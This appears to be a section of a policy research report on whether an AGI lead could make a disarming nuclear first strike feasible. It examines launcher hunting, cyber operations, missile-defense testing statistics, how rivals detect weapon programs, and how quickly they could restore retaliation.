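The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, in which Lieber and Press summarize their own research, acknowledges that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. The US Air Force's postwar survey found no indisputable proof that its aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers, as opposed to decoys and other vehicles. Lieber and Press point out that sensors have improved greatly since then.

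A more recent case is the 2026 war against Iran, in which one of President Trump's stated aims was to destroy Iran's ballistic missile capabilities (Sullivan 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). In November the United States estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half its prewar stock, Ben Ari (2026) reported on the Israeli news site ynet. This is weak evidence about the search for launchers, because Iran was rearming by then and the estimate covers missiles rather than launchers. Still, months of bombing by two of the world's best-equipped air forces had not disarmed a country with far fewer resources than Russia or China.

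Lieber and Press accept that defenders will respond, and Lieber told Inside Science that North Korea would find countermeasures to whatever the United States developed. But they expect the searching side to come out ahead, partly because it is usually richer and understands sensors better. They also argue that many countermeasures create new weaknesses. Keeping radio silence hides a launcher from eavesdroppers but makes it easier to cut off from its commanders. A launcher that avoids roads near the coast to stay away from offshore drones leaves a smaller area to search. The defender also has to defeat satellites, drones and hidden ground sensors at the same time.

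This argument is convincing for North Korea but weaker for Russia and China, which can afford many decoys and can threaten the satellites. An AGI lead would widen the gap in research, but the defender does not need equally good AI to put up netting or build extra trucks. The attacker's best chance may come early, when it can analyze old and new data with much better software and the defender has not yet changed how it operates its launchers.

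### Cyber operations against command networks

AI could also help an attacker hack the networks that warn a rival's leaders of an attack and carry their orders. Like image analysis, hacking needs no factories or rockets, so production would cause little delay. Winter-Levy considers it the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems, though he is very uncertain how well it would work. He thinks it might be most useful for delaying retaliation while the attacker dealt with submarines and launchers.

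Relying on that delay would be risky. The American command system has more than 150 components, and nuclear states have backups that use different frequencies and software. Some of these backups may not be digital. The attacker would probably have to keep its access secret for a long time. A software update could remove that access, and if the rival discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was imminent. The rival could also use AI to find and fix its own weaknesses.

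The attacker could not rehearse on the real network without risking discovery. It would have to practice on a copy, which would be only as accurate as what the attacker knew about a closely guarded system. Even if it had a 90 percent chance of blocking each of five independent channels, its chance of blocking all five would be only 59 percent.

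## Testing and validation before a leader could rely on the system

An attacker cannot rehearse the rest of a disarming strike on the real target either. It can test most of the parts separately, but testing the whole plan would mean starting a nuclear war. The leader would have to infer from those separate tests that everything would work together the first time, against an opponent trying to make it fail.

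### What an attacker can and cannot test

| Part of the strike | What the attacker can try | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors | Hitting its own target missiles | The rival's real warheads and decoys |
| Tracking submarines | Hunting its own submarines, or trailing the rival's in peacetime | Holding every rival submarine at once in a crisis |
| Finding mobile launchers | Predicting where launchers will go, then checking | Hiding places and decoys the rival saves for war |
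| Cyberattacks | Attacking a copy of the rival's network | The network itself |
| The whole strike | Exercises and simulations | Success against everything at the same moment |

Tracking is the easiest part to check. If the attacker's software predicts when a missile submarine will return to port, or which shelter a launcher will use tonight, analysts can wait and see whether the prediction was right. Thousands of correct predictions would be good evidence that the software works in peacetime. A navy can also hunt its own submarines and compare the results with the submarines' logs, although its submarines sound different from the rival's. But correct predictions about known submarines and launchers would not prove that the attacker had found all the rival's submarines and launchers.

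### The record of Ground-based Midcourse Defense

Interceptors have a public test record. The American Physical Society counts 11 hits in the 20 intercept tests of Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) since 1999, which matches the 55 percent that Pimpale uses. Other counts differ. The Pentagon claimed nine hits in the first 17 tests, but Grego (2014), in *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, accepted only eight. American Machinist's *Boeing, Raytheon Report Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) describes the latest hit, in December 2023, as the program's 13th. The Missile Defense Agency also publishes a much higher success rate, 92 hits in 112 attempts, but most of those were by interceptors designed to stop shorter-range missiles.

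Twenty tests are too few to measure reliability well. With 11 hits, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from 32 to 77 percent, and that interval treats all the interceptors as one design. CSIS's *Ground-based Interceptor Development* lists the tests up to early 2016, in which prototype kill vehicles hit five of ten targets, the first deployed type hit three of four, and its successor hit one of three. For the first deployed type alone, the same interval runs from 19 to 99 percent.

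The tests were also easier than a real attack would be. According to the American Physical Society, only two of them used a target that imitated the warhead of an intercontinental missile. The Missile Defense Agency announced the first of these in *Homeland Missile Defense System Successfully Intercepts ICBM Target* (2017). It took place in May 2017, more than 12 years after the first interceptors went into their silos. The agency timed every successful test so that the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. When it included decoys, it made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to expect the difference. The agency has never tested GMD against several missiles at once, and it has fired more than one interceptor at a target only once, when it fired two.

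The agency has reasons to keep the tests easy. Each one costs $200 million to $300 million, and the agency regards a hit as a message to potential adversaries. A public miss would send the opposite message. An attacker who wanted to know whether its own interceptors worked would have to run harder tests, in which they failed more often.

Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Missile Defense Agency disputed the physicists' conclusions. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges weapons independently of the agencies that develop them, takes a position between the two. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 assessment, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, says GMD has demonstrated that it can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, provided all the system's sensors are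 working. It also found that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a specific new capability rather than to imitate combat, and that nobody has rigorously tested the whole defense against cyberattack in realistic conditions. GMD attempted no intercepts that year. In its one flight test, in June 2025, a radar tracked a real target and GMD simulated the interception.

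CSIS takes a more generous view of the failures, concluding that the basic technology is sound and that the faults behind them are normal in development. The eight misses it lists had causes as varied as a blocked coolant line, a software error and a rusted silo arm, and only one fault spoiled more than one test. This is a fair defense of a system meant to stop a few North Korean missiles. It would be less comforting to an attacker who can tolerate few mistakes, because a long run of unrelated faults suggests that there are more to find.

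### How many tests reliability takes

Suppose a weapon fails with probability q each time, independently. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 percent, a clean record is good evidence that the failure rate is lower than q. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 for small q gives

q ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n tests, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing 99 percent reliability at that confidence level therefore takes about 300 tests with no failures, or about 470 with one failure.

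A disarming strike needs very high reliability because it has so many targets. The table is for an attacker who must destroy or intercept all of 100 targets, assuming the result for each target is independent of the others.

| Reliability against each target | Clean tests needed to support it | Chance of complete success | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 299 | 37% | 1 |
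| 99.9% | About 3,000 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | About 30,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

At GMD's pace of 20 tests in 25 years, 300 tests would take 375 years, and at present prices they would cost $60 billion to $90 billion. They would still take almost six years at one a week, and ten months at one a day. A state might manage daily tests if it made interceptors and target missiles by the thousand.

A country with AGI would need somewhere to test its missile defenses. In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) rejected the Missile Defense Agency's test plan because the agency lacked the resources to carry it out. One problem was a pair of aging ships that collect data during long-range tests. The agency has since fully funded one replacement and partly funded another, and it expects them to be fully operational in fiscal 2030 and 2031. It is also trying to test more often.

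Attackers can get by with fewer flight tests if they fire several weapons at each target. If each weapon has a 90 percent chance of success, three together have a 99.9 percent chance, and showing that a single weapon is 90 percent reliable takes only 29 tests without a failure. This reduction in testing depends entirely on the three weapons failing independently.

The other approach is to test components, which is much cheaper. A kill vehicle with 20 essential parts would be 99 percent reliable if each part were 99.95 percent reliable. Showing that takes about 6,000 tests of each part without a failure, which is feasible for a valve on a test bench. Software is even cheaper to test repeatedly. Golden Dome began with software-focused tests, which its director disclosed in August 2026. One took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lt. Gen. Brian Gibson, the program's vice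 director, told DefenseScoop that the tests covered larger distances than any before and that he wanted later tests to find the point of failure.

But parts that work separately can still fail together. CSIS found that flight tests were among the best ways to discover faults that ground tests had missed. Engineers also learn more from flight data than whether the interceptor hit, so they may reasonably trust a design before it has passed 300 tests. Even well-established interceptors fall short of the higher standard of statistical proof. The previous year's edition of DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* judged that the newest versions of the Navy's SM-3 met their reliability targets, "but not with statistical confidence", because the Navy had fired so few.

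### Flaws that every weapon shares

The only fault that CSIS found in more than one GMD test shows why independence is a risky assumption. In July 2001 engineers noticed that a kill vehicle's picture of its target had shifted. Vibration had disturbed the instrument that measures the vehicle's own motion, though the engineers first suspected electromagnetic interference. The fault caused no misses for nine years. Then the agency installed a more sensitive instrument in its upgraded kill vehicle, and in December 2010 vibration made the vehicle miss. Engineers mounted the instrument in a cradle that absorbs vibration and changed its software, and the upgraded vehicle hit a target in June 2014, almost 13 years after the shift was first noticed.

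Every upgraded kill vehicle had the same weakness, so firing more of them at each warhead would not have helped much. Suppose an attacker fires three interceptors at each of 100 surviving warheads, and each interceptor is 90 percent reliable. If the interceptors fail independently, the chance of stopping all 100 warheads is 90 percent, and in most of the remaining cases a single warhead gets through. A 5 percent chance of a hidden flaw that makes every interceptor miss would lower the chance of complete success only to 86 percent, but it would also create a one-in-20 chance that all 100 warheads get through.

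Shared flaws can also make complete success more likely than the table suggests. If the attacker has a 1 percent chance of missing each target, and all of that risk comes from one shared flaw, it will destroy every target 99 percent of the time and none 1 percent of the time. The 37 percent figure is therefore not a forecast for a real strike. A leader would need to know how much of the risk comes from shared flaws, and hit rates alone do not show that.

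Tests reveal a flaw shared by every interceptor only if they reproduce the conditions that trigger it. Three hundred clean tests against the attacker's own decoys would provide little evidence about a flaw that appears only against the rival's. Identical interceptors from an automated factory would be easier to judge from a sample than the early GMD kill vehicles, which all differed slightly because workers built each by hand in about 130,000 steps. But a design flaw would be in every interceptor the factory built.

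Faster design work could make validation harder. If AI improved an interceptor every month, engineers would have to decide each time which earlier test results were still valid. Improvements can also introduce new faults, as the more sensitive instrument in the GMD kill vehicle did.

### Whether simulation can replace tests

Simulation is the obvious way for AI to shorten testing, since a computer can simulate a million interceptions overnight. In 2024 GAO found that the Missile Defense Agency planned to base key decisions about the Next Generation Interceptor on simulations that left out some of the conditions in which the military plans to use it. The Pentagon kept those conditions secret, but GAO confirmed that they matched what the command responsible for homeland defense had described. Agency officials generally denied that the omissions put their near-term assessments at risk. GAO warned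 that the agency might not be able to verify the interceptor's performance until well after fielding it.

AI could quickly fix part of the testing problem. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the missile defense system without an all-digital simulation, which the Missile Defense Agency has stopped funding. Writing that simulation is mostly software work, so a government with AGI and a strong reason to hurry might have it within months.

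The simulation would then need data. The United States has maintained its nuclear warheads without explosive tests since 1992, partly by simulating them, which shows that simulation can replace testing in some circumstances. But those simulations rely on data from more than 1,000 past nuclear explosions, and they mainly model designs that have already been tested. A new interceptor would have no such history. DOT&E notes, for example, that the agency cannot validate its models of the debris left by a successful interception without flight tests against realistic targets. That debris could confuse the next interceptors to arrive, which is a problem only when several warheads come at once.

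Data about the opponent is even harder to get. Models of enemy missiles can take several years to develop, and DOT&E has warned since fiscal 2021 that adversaries are changing their missiles faster than the agency can model them or build targets that imitate them. Better coordination would help somewhat. GAO found that the intelligence center responsible for assessing these missiles had not been invited to the new interceptor's design reviews. The agency and the intelligence services have since set up a permanent joint program to model threats.

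AI could also simulate thousands of possible decoys instead of waiting for an accurate model of one. DOT&E has recommended a similar approach, in which testers can vary the characteristics of simulated threats. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, proposed in 2010 that outside experts act as a "red team" and invent ways to defeat the defense. An AGI could do this continuously. The attacker would learn which decoys its interceptors could not handle, but not whether the rival had built them.

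The rival may also falsify the data. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that states could alter their own missile tests to mislead any AI trained on the results. Even extensive simulation might not reveal the deception, because engineers could use the same false data to train the interceptor's software and to build the simulator. The interceptor would then perform very well in the simulator and badly in war.

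AI simulation could replace many tests of the attacker's own hardware once enough real flights had confirmed the models, but far fewer of the tests that depend on knowing what the rival will do.

### Doctrine, rehearsal and approval

Even when the equipment works, people need a plan for using it and must know how to carry it out. Commanders must decide who fires at what and in which order, and what to do if a sensor fails. Orbital interceptors are especially difficult to plan for because, if they are to fire without waiting for a decision, a leader must give permission in advance, knowing that the system might mistake a satellite launch for an attack.

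Crews then have to practice, which can conflict with their other duties. In fiscal 2024 the Missile Defense Agency canceled a flight test of THAAD because real-world events made the unit and some equipment unavailable. The next test to fire a THAAD interceptor is due in fiscal 2027, eight years after the last. A full rehearsal of a disarming strike would need submarine crews, missile crews, satellite operators and hackers to be available at the same time.

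Nobody has published a schedule for validating a disarming strike, but the new missile defense radar in Alaska gives some idea of how slow validation can be. Five years passed between the installation of its antennas and its acceptance for operations. According to CSIS, it first tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile in a flight test in 2025, the last of those years. An urgent program could surely be faster, but it would also have to validate many more systems and the links between them.

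Governments can skip much of this testing, as the United States did when it put GMD interceptors in silos before testing them in that configuration. Military leaders then expressed confidence in the system despite its thin test record. Hudson Institute's *The Ground-Based Midcourse Defense System* quotes Admiral William Gortney, then the commander responsible for homeland defense, as having "high confidence" that it could defeat an intercontinental missile, although GMD had never been tested against a target of that class at the time. His confidence was not unreasonable for a single missile, since GMD could fire several interceptors at it.

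Deploying an unproven defense such as GMD is a much easier decision than launching a first strike. If the defense fails, the country is roughly where it would have been without it, whereas a failed disarming strike provokes retaliation that waiting might have avoided.

Lalwani doubts that a president would rely on an AI system alone for such a decision. She asked listeners to imagine someone telling the president that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would presumably ask generals and intelligence officials whether they agreed, and they might have no independent way to check. Their review could take months, particularly if the AI had used methods that no human analyst understood.

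### How much proof a leader would demand

A leader in a crisis might accept much less certainty, because waiting is also dangerous if the rival seems about to attack. Suppose the rival's first strike would kill 100 million of the leader's people, while retaliation by whatever survived a disarming strike would kill 5 million on average. Counting only those deaths, striking first looks better once the leader thinks the chance of an attack is above 5 percent. In calm times the chance is far lower, so the same weapons would not justify a strike. But a crisis also makes a disarming strike less likely to succeed, because the rival disperses its forces. Since most of the evidence about the system comes from peacetime, leaders may be most willing to accept weak evidence when it is least relevant.

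Damage limitation, which means reducing the harm from a nuclear war rather than preventing all retaliation, does not require a perfect defense. The American Physical Society acknowledges that people may value a partial defense for this purpose, or for making a preemptive attack easier. A system that stopped 95 of 100 warheads would fail by the standard of a disarming strike, but it would save a great many lives in a war that was going to happen anyway. Supporting a claim of 95% reliability takes 59 tests without a failure, rather than thousands, but that is still about three times as many tests as GMD has had. The society estimates that one warhead over a major American city could kill a million people, so the five that got through might kill 5 million. Strategists disagree about whether a leader would ever accept such a loss.

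Trust in AI advice may also grow. A president who had relied on an AI for years, and had seen it make thousands of correct predictions about foreign militaries, might not share the doubts that Lalwani expects leaders to have today. That record would be evidence of the AI's accuracy on similar questions, but whether a first strike would succeed is a different kind of question, because no state has ever attempted one against a nuclear-armed rival. A leader who trusted the AI anyway could shorten fielding time by months or years, but the strike would be no more likely to work.

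## What rivals could see being built

Years of production, launches and tests help the rival only if its analysts see the activity and work out what it is for. They might photograph a construction site within weeks and still argue about its purpose for years. Once they agree, the rival's leaders have to decide what to do, and that decision is the first part of adaptation time, A.

### The signs each stage leaves

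The delays in this table are rough estimates for a rival that is already looking.

| Sign | Who can see it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets and contracts | Anyone, unless the program is classified | Often years before hardware exists |
| Hiring | Readers of job advertisements; for secret projects, intelligence services | Weeks to months |
| Factory construction | Buyers of commercial satellite images | Weeks to months |
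| Flight tests | States with infrared satellites and radar | Minutes |
| Launches and orbits | Intelligence services and amateur trackers | Hours to weeks |
| Ships laying sensors | Ship-tracking services see the ship; navies may see what it lowers | Days for the ship, perhaps years for the sensors |
| New software | Spies and hackers | Possibly never |

Rivals have warning of an open program from the start. Russia was already objecting to American plans for weapons in orbit in September 2026, more than three years before the Space Force expects to start buying interceptors for Golden Dome. The Russian diplomat Gennady Gatilov said the plans endangered talks on a new nuclear treaty, according to the newspaper Izvestia (Fenin, 2026).

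A government cannot easily hide a rocket-motor plant, even if it classifies the budget, but a rival would still struggle to tell how much the plant produces. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* pointed out in 1985 that nobody could count interceptors in storage without visiting the factories and depots.

Flight tests are harder to hide. According to the Pentagon, China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch (Korda 2026, *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*). Satellites stay visible after launch, and hobbyists with cameras and radio receivers publish the orbits of some that the United States leaves out of its public catalog. In 2025 Scott Tilley, a Canadian amateur, found SpaceX's Starshield satellites transmitting on frequencies normally used for sending signals up to satellites.

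A country can disguise what its ships are doing. In 1974 the CIA used a supposed deep-sea mining vessel to lift part of a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific floor. Soviet crews watched it work and apparently did not understand its purpose. But laying tens of thousands of sensors would be harder to disguise, because it would take many voyages, some into waters that the rival's navy patrols.

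### China's silo fields

In June 2021 the American researchers Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth revealed that China was building about 120 missile silos near Yumen, in its western desert. They had spent weeks searching commercial satellite photos, according to *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (Anchorage Daily News, 2021). *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) dates the first work to March 2020 and most of it to after February 2021. The two researchers had at first overlooked the earlier construction in old images.

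The field covers about 700 square miles and one high-resolution image covers about 30, so photographing it once would have taken at least 24 images. Outside researchers had no reason to order them. Eveleth instead used images from the company Planet, which photographs large areas almost every day. These images show only details larger than about 3 meters, but that was enough to locate each building site by the shelter over it. The shelters were identical and hid the details of the silos, but analysts already knew them from a missile training area at Jilantai, where silo parts had been visible outside the shelters.

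Researchers found the next two fields much sooner. The dates below come mainly from Kristensen and Korda (2021).

| Field | Silos, as estimated in 2021 | Work began | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | 120 | March 2020 | Late June 2021 | 15 months |
| Hami | 110 | February 2021 | Late July 2021 | 5 months |
| Ordos | About 40 | April or May 2021 | Mid-August 2021 | 3–4 months |

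The Federation of American Scientists found the Hami field, and a US Air Force education institute publicized the one near Ordos, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. These delays run until the public learned of the fields. The US government may have known sooner, since its officials had said for several years, without giving details, that China planned to at least double its stockpile.

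Even a 15-month delay left rivals plenty of time to respond. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* reported that by late 2021 China had removed the shelters from at least 29 of the Yumen silos, but that the fields were still many years from fully operational. In December 2025, more than five and a half years after work began, the Pentagon said China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the silos at the three fields.

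Commercial images show much less about what is inside the silos. Korda wrote in January 2026 that the Federation's team, which regularly monitors the fields, had not found enough evidence to confirm the Pentagon's figure. Lewis leaned strongly toward thinking that China would build more silos than missiles, so that an attacker would waste warheads on empty ones. Eveleth was neutral on this question. Some people wrongly suggested that the structures were windmills, though the Federation did find a similar pattern elsewhere in China that sharper images showed to be windmills.

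AI can make this kind of search much faster. At 3 meters per pixel, one picture of all of China has about a trillion pixels, far too many for people to check every day. Software that recognized the shelters could check them daily, and a state that had lost the AGI race could still run it, because the task needs only ordinary image recognition. China built the first 11 shelters at Yumen between March and October 2020, and they were solid buildings like those already seen at Jilantai. Software trained on Jilantai might have found the field at least eight months before Eveleth did. Such software would be less useful for spotting a new kind of weapon plant, because it would have no earlier examples to learn from.

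### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American spy satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to run a national missile defense. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 760 kilometers from the nearest border.

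The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) compared the Soviet radar at Abalakovo with similar ones and estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years before it was discovered. By the time of the discovery, most of the frame was up for its receiver, which was designed to be 86 meters high. Cloud and the long Arctic night helped delay the discovery.

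Working out the radar's purpose took much longer. The image analysts judged that it was for early warning because its antennas leaned back 20 degrees, like those of other warning radars, while the radars that managed Moscow's missile defenses leaned back 25 degrees. But Pentagon officials stressed that it might be an early part of a nationwide defense. The New York Times' *C.I.A. SAYS NEW RADAR IN SIBERIA IS 'POTENTIALLY QUITE VULNERABLE'* (1986) reported that the dispute continued.

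The Soviet Union said that the radar tracked objects in space. The Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded in an internal note of December 1986 that it contradicted the treaty, but Soviet negotiators still repeated this claim about space tracking in 1988 (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). The foreign minister admitted the violation in October 1989 (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*), more than six years after the satellite had found the radar.

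The United States saw little need to respond militarily. By 1985 the Pentagon had not asked for extra money for decoys or maneuvering warheads to offset Soviet treaty violations. The Federation of American Scientists had argued in 1984 that a single vulnerable radar was not a new missile defense system, and that the United States still had 5,000 warheads on submarines. Waiting turned out to be reasonable, because the nationwide defense never appeared. Such a defense would also have needed many interceptors, which would have given the United States more signs to look for.

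### What ended with New START

The 1972 treaty also protected the satellites that each side used to watch the other. Both sides promised not to interfere with them or deliberately hide weapons from them, as Krepon (2010) explains in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, also banned such interference until it expired on February 5, 2026.

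Much of the treaty's monitoring had stopped before it expired. The two countries used to make 18 inspections a year, but these ended during the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing data on its forces, notifications about them and telemetry (measurements that a missile transmits in flight), and the United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026). The expiry therefore mainly removed the limits on weapons and the legal protection for satellites.

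Michael Elliott, who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, expects intelligence estimates to become less precise without inspections (Dumbacher 2026, in *Nukes Without Limits?*). Satellites can still reveal a good deal. The United States used its own intelligence systems, not inspections, to judge that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024.

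The treaty would have revealed little about the systems a disarming strike needs most. It covered long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads, but not interceptors, tracking satellites or undersea sensors, and China never joined. The lost protection for satellites matters more, because if someone now blinds an early-warning satellite, its owner may suspect that an attack has begun. Talks on a replacement treaty had not started by late September 2026, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

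### Programs that stayed hidden

Before spy satellites, American intelligence missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough in missiles and space, including the first intercontinental missile tests and Sputnik, according to an introduction to research by David (2020).

The American listening network SOSUS stayed partly hidden for much longer. The US Navy opened its first operational station in 1954 and did not declassify the network's mission until 1991. Its cover story was that the shore stations did oceanographic research. The Soviets may have known about some of the hydrophones, but they seem not to have understood how well the Navy could track their submarines until John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets around the end of 1967, about 13 years after the first station opened.

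Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI poses a similar problem. If a state used better AI to process images and signals it already collects, nothing would change outside its computers, so a rival might not know a breakthrough had occurred. The rival would, however, see a large missile defense or an ocean full of sensors.

An attacker might field the software for a disarming strike in a few months, while its rival might take years to notice. But the attacker would still need weapons to carry out the strike, so the states most at risk would be those with arsenals small enough to destroy with the weapons it already has.

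The rival could get some warning by watching general AI progress. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that American AI projects are probably not secure enough to keep China from following their technical work, but that predicting a new technology's effects is much harder than tracking its development. Many influential people in China also doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might dismiss accurate reports. More directly, the rival could test its own AI on satellite images of its own launchers. If the AI could find them, the leader's probably could too.

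### Weapons disguised as a civilian constellation

Pimpale's covert route would hide orbital nuclear weapons inside a constellation that looks like a space data center. Building these weapons openly would violate the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The cover story is believable because several companies plan real data centers in space.

The orbits of data center satellites would make some weapons easier to disguise than others. Data centers need steady sunlight, so their best orbits follow the line between day and night. As the Earth turns, most places pass under those orbits only about twice a day. Interceptors in those orbits would leave long gaps in which a surviving submarine could fire. Weapons meant to strike the ground would be easier to disguise, because the attacker chooses when to strike, but targets spread across many time zones would not all be underneath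 at once.

Outside observers could also check whether a satellite is built like a data center. Companies already sell pictures of satellites taken from other satellites, which might show whether it has the large solar panels and radiators a data center would need. Air resistance is another clue in low orbit, because it slows a light satellite with broad panels faster than a compact one full of propellant. The attacker could pass both checks by building real data centers with a few weapons inside, but each satellite would then cost more.

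Testing adds to the risk of exposure, because infrared sensors might detect the exhaust when a satellite fires a powerful rocket. Suppose each test had only a 2 percent chance of revealing the program, independently of the others. Supporting a claim of 95 percent reliability would take 59 tests without a failure, and the program would have a 30 percent chance of staying secret through all of them. A claim of 99 percent reliability would take 300 such tests, and the chance of staying secret would fall to 0.2 percent. Tests on the ground would be easier to hide, but they would give the leader less reason to trust the weapon.

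Spies and defectors might expose the plan first. If 10,000 people knew the secret and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing it in any year, the secret would have about a 5 percent chance of lasting three years. If AI did most of the engineering, the attacker might need to tell only 100 people. That would raise the chance to about 97 percent, although the rival could still try to hack the attacker's computers.

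Closed societies can keep secrets much longer than this arithmetic suggests. From the early 1970s, the Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons program through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization with tens of thousands of employees. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn the program's scale until the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. However, Biopreparat could hide its work inside buildings, whereas rivals could see a constellation through telescopes. Pimpale's disguise therefore seems more plausible for a few weapons that need little testing in orbit than for a shield of 100,000 interceptors.

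### Reacting to a threat that does not exist

Poor information can also lead a rival to overestimate what is being built. In the late 1950s, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. President Kennedy sped up Polaris and Minuteman in early 1961. By that September, images from the first spy satellites had helped American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

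A state may also respond to a weapon that its opponent has not built yet. Lewis and Eveleth think China is expanding its nuclear forces partly so that enough missiles would survive a first strike to defeat American missile defenses. Existing defenses do not require this expansion, but silos take years to build, so China could respond too late if it waited for the defenses to improve. This makes it hard to tell an overreaction from sensible planning.

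AI gives leaders no obvious point at which to respond. Delaney notes that an AI project can grow in small steps, none of which crosses a clear red line. A nervous rival might therefore act too early, perhaps by giving lower-ranking officers the authority to launch missiles. Winter-Levy warns that measures like this increase the risk of an accident. That risk rises even if the feared capability does not exist. Lalwani advises governments to be careful about boasting that AI will give them a wonder weapon.

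Physical evidence can sometimes calm such fears. In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress walk around the Krasnoyarsk radar. A state accused of having software that can find every mobile launcher would have a much harder time proving that it had no such software.

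## How quickly rivals could restore their ability to retaliate

Adaptation time, A, depends on which fix the rival chooses. Some fixes need only an order, others need fabric and trucks, and others need a new generation of submarines. The rival can combine them, using quick measures for the first year or two while it builds the slower ones.

| Response | Time needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disperse bombers and launchers | Hours to days | United States, October 1962 |
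| Launch on warning | Days, if the sensors exist | None in war |
| Deploy decoys | Weeks to months | Ukraine, June to August 2022 |
| Change submarine patrols | Weeks to months | Soviet Union, November 1983 to May 1984 |
| Add warheads to existing missiles | Months to years | In reverse: United States, 2010 to 2014 |
| Build silos | Two to six years | China, from March 2020 |
| Field an unusual weapon | A decade or more | Russia's Poseidon, from 2015 or earlier |
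| Quiet a submarine fleet | A decade or more | Soviet Union, 1970s and 1980s |

### The first few days

A state that fears attack can start by moving the weapons it already has. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US Air Force spread 183 medium bombers across 33 airfields and kept about an eighth of its B-52s in the air. Russia and China could similarly drive their launchers out of garrison and send more submarines to sea. If an attacker had an independent 50 percent chance of tracking each submarine at sea, its chance of tracking all of them would fall from 25 percent with two at sea to less than 1 percent with seven. Neither country could keep this up indefinitely, because crews tire and submarines need repairs.

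A state that already has warning satellites, radars and missiles that can fire immediately can adopt launch on warning just by deciding to. According to Pimpale, the United States, Russia and China all have policies that permit it. Under a 1981 directive, the United States did not rely on launching missiles before Soviet warheads landed, but wanted to keep Soviet planners unsure whether it would. In 2024 Russia announced that it might use nuclear weapons if it had reliable information that a massive air and space attack was crossing its border. A Chinese military text describes firing back before the enemy's warheads arrive. Pimpale still suspects that all three would wait for at least one explosion before retaliating.

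Missiles launched on warning, before they can be destroyed on the ground, would make the attacker's defense much harder. If 100 of them were launched together from one silo field, stopping them in the boost phase would take 78,000 orbital interceptors at the Congressional Budget Office's ratio of 780 per missile. But launch on warning may be too slow against submarines firing from near the coast, and a state without early-warning sensors cannot adopt it quickly. The Soviet Union began launching warning satellites in the early 1970s and did not accept the system for service until 1982.

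### Weeks and months

Decoys are among the quickest things to build. American HIMARS rocket launchers reached Ukraine in June 2022, and by the end of August Ukrainian officials said that wooden copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Nuclear launchers are larger, and an attacker with AGI would be harder to fool, so a wooden copy might not be enough. The example mainly shows that a first attempt takes little time or industrial capacity.

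Similar tricks exist at sea. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a navy could play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, or jam the attacker's sensors. Changing where submarines patrol takes somewhat longer. In November 1983, as new American missiles arrived in West Germany, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov announced that he would move nuclear-armed submarines closer to the United States. In May 1984 the Soviet defense minister said that more of them were there. The Soviets moved them to threaten American targets at shorter range rather than to hide them, but a navy could redirect patrols for safety just as fast.

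Adding warheads to existing missiles takes time because crews have to open each missile and move warheads from storage under guard. No state has done this in a hurry. The United States decided in 2010 to do the reverse, reducing each of its silo missiles to one warhead, and finished in 2014. An urgent program would be faster, and submarines could take on warheads within months as they returned to port. Extra warheads would not help a missile get past orbital interceptors in its boost phase, but they would give the later layers of the defense more targets.

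### New silos, missiles and undersea weapons

China has probably loaded about 20 of its new silos a year since work on them began in March 2020. The United States put about 300 Minuteman missiles a year into silos in the early 1960s, so China's pace is not a physical limit. Even before any missiles arrived, the roughly 270 silos that researchers counted in 2021 could absorb 540 of an attacker's warheads, at two per silo.

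China's warhead stockpile has grown faster than its number of loaded silos. Pimpale cites Pentagon estimates of just over 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2025, with a forecast of 1,000 by 2030. That is an increase of about 80 warheads a year without AGI.

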